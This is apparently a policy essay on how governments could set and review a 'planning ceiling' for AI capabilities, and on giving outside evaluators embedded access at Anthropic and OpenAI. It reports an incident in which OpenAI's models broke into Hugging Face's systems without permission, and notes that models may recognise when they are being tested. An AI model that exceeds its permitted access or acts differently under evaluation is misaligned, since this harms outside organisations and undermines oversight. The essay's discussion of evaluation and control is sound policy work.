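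Crossing a developer's danger threshold should also start a review, but it can be hard to tell whether this has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. METR published the review almost four months later, on 5 November. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

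Because developers judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold, the issuing authority should start a review when either the developer or an outside evaluator with access to the evidence thinks it plausible that a model has crossed one.

The third trigger is a serious incident, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers without permission. The authority should start its review as soon as it learns of the incident, because a thorough account could take months and the ceiling may need a provisional change before then. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they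 considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Estimates of how fast AI is improving are less suitable as triggers. In recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic put the speed-up in its progress at 1.5 times or more and then at 1.7. METR's November estimate was 1.9. A trigger set at 1.8 would have fired, but METR's estimate was higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models, and its uncertainty range includes the earlier figures. The authority should look at such estimates in its regular checks, when it can ask whether progress has changed or only the data.

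Together, the three triggers would have fired at least three times in the year or so to November 2026. An authority could combine reviews that fell close together, but it should publish an answer within about a month of each trigger. A capability that doubles every four months grows by 19% in a month.

While the doubling time remains near four months, it is reasonable to reissue the ceiling in full at least every six months. With a year of lead time, the ceiling then needs to be about 23 times the present level. Anthropic already produces its risk reports roughly every six months, so each review would have new evidence to consider. Between full reissues, the authority could check the growth rate every three months without reviewing every assumption. If the doubling time returned to seven months and stayed there, a ceiling reissued yearly with the same lead time would need to be only about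 11 times the present level.

### Which institution could issue an AI ceiling

Developers know the most about their own systems but also have the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research shows why outsiders need to check developers' reasoning. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Infobae reports that in later polls, Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence about the company's overall speed.

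The conflict of interest may also push estimates upward. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful AI agents with the wrong goals could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the capabilities that worry regulators may also impress investors. A planner therefore cannot correct a developer's estimate by assuming that it is too low.

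Government institutes are more independent of the companies and can put a ceiling directly into official plans. AISI already measures capability and helped the Government Office for Science write the 2026 scenarios. But the British government can tell British hospitals what to prepare for much more easily than it can make an American company hand over its unreleased models. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes.

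An international panel, such as the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*, could give many countries the same figure, but it would be slow because its scientists and governments would need time to agree. California took 34 months to act on the IPCC's doubts about H++. At a 4-month doubling time, AI capability would grow about 360-fold over such a delay. A panel is better suited to agreeing on definitions and methods, which should change slowly, than to producing each new figure.

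Independent forecasters can move quickly. The AI Futures Project, for example, updates its forecasts quarterly and needs no government's approval. But outsiders have to work mostly from public models, and several well-informed forecasters underestimated progress in 2026. Nobody has to use their figures. They are therefore poorly suited to issuing an official ceiling, though they are useful for challenging one.

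None of the four has both the evidence and the authority. Governments could use the law to get the evidence, or outside evaluators could obtain it from the companies.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is using it internally, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the incident supports its argument.

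*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal as part of a call to slow the improvement of AI models. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how models were trained. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same level of access.

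Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier make narrow checks and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the highest tier.

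OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for two of them are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; OpenAI selects the employees it can speak to | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
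| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | No results about internal-only models |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Of the other two assessors, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

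In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that OpenAI's programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the terms may change.

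The restriction on internal models matters most for a planning ceiling, because the ceiling has to cover unreleased systems. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version will cover only released models. A government that relied on the public version could set its ceiling below the capabilities of models OpenAI already had.

Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's November study, which the company had arranged separately from the embedded evaluators. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too. His argument doesn't rule out an evaluator showing the evidence in confidence to the body that issues the ceiling, which could then publish a figure and a general explanation.

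Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. But those inspectors come from a regulator with legal powers, while METR has only the access Anthropic grants. A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could decline to renew that access.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers create another conflict of interest. METR does not accept payment for its company reviews, though developers have given it free use of their models, and Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer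 should have this job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes independence in its criteria and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they are evaluating.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Laws that protect staff who talk to an approved evaluator would help more than more voluntary promises from companies.

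### Dividing the work between three bodies

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and a government agency that can block dangerous models. Responsibility for a planning ceiling could be divided similarly, with one body assessing the evidence, another adopting the ceiling and a third auditing the result.

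In Britain, AISI could do the assessment, using confidential evidence from embedded evaluators. The Cabinet Office could adopt the resulting ceiling and tell departments to use it, since the danger affects many industries. An outside panel could audit the ceiling. Dividing the roles this way, as with flood defences, would keep the cost of protection out of the estimate.

Dividing the work also takes time. If each of the three bodies needs two months and they work in sequence, the ceiling is six months old when it takes effect, which multiplies the headroom needed by 2.8 at a 4-month doubling time. Auditing after publication would cut the delay to four months and the factor to 2. This is worth doing because the ceiling is revised every six months, so the auditor could soon correct any errors.

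A greater danger is that each body waits for another, as happened before Fukushima. The Cabinet Office should therefore have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to adopt the assessors' new ceiling or publish a reason for rejecting it. If it does neither, the new ceiling should take effect provisionally, though ministers could still refuse to pay for more protection.

METR should not be the auditor, despite its experience. It devised the time horizon, reviews Anthropic's risk reports, has staff inside Anthropic and will assess OpenAI's largest training run. If its measurements share a flaw, METR would probably miss it in an audit. Independent forecasters could do part of the job by comparing each expired ceiling with what AI systems could actually do.
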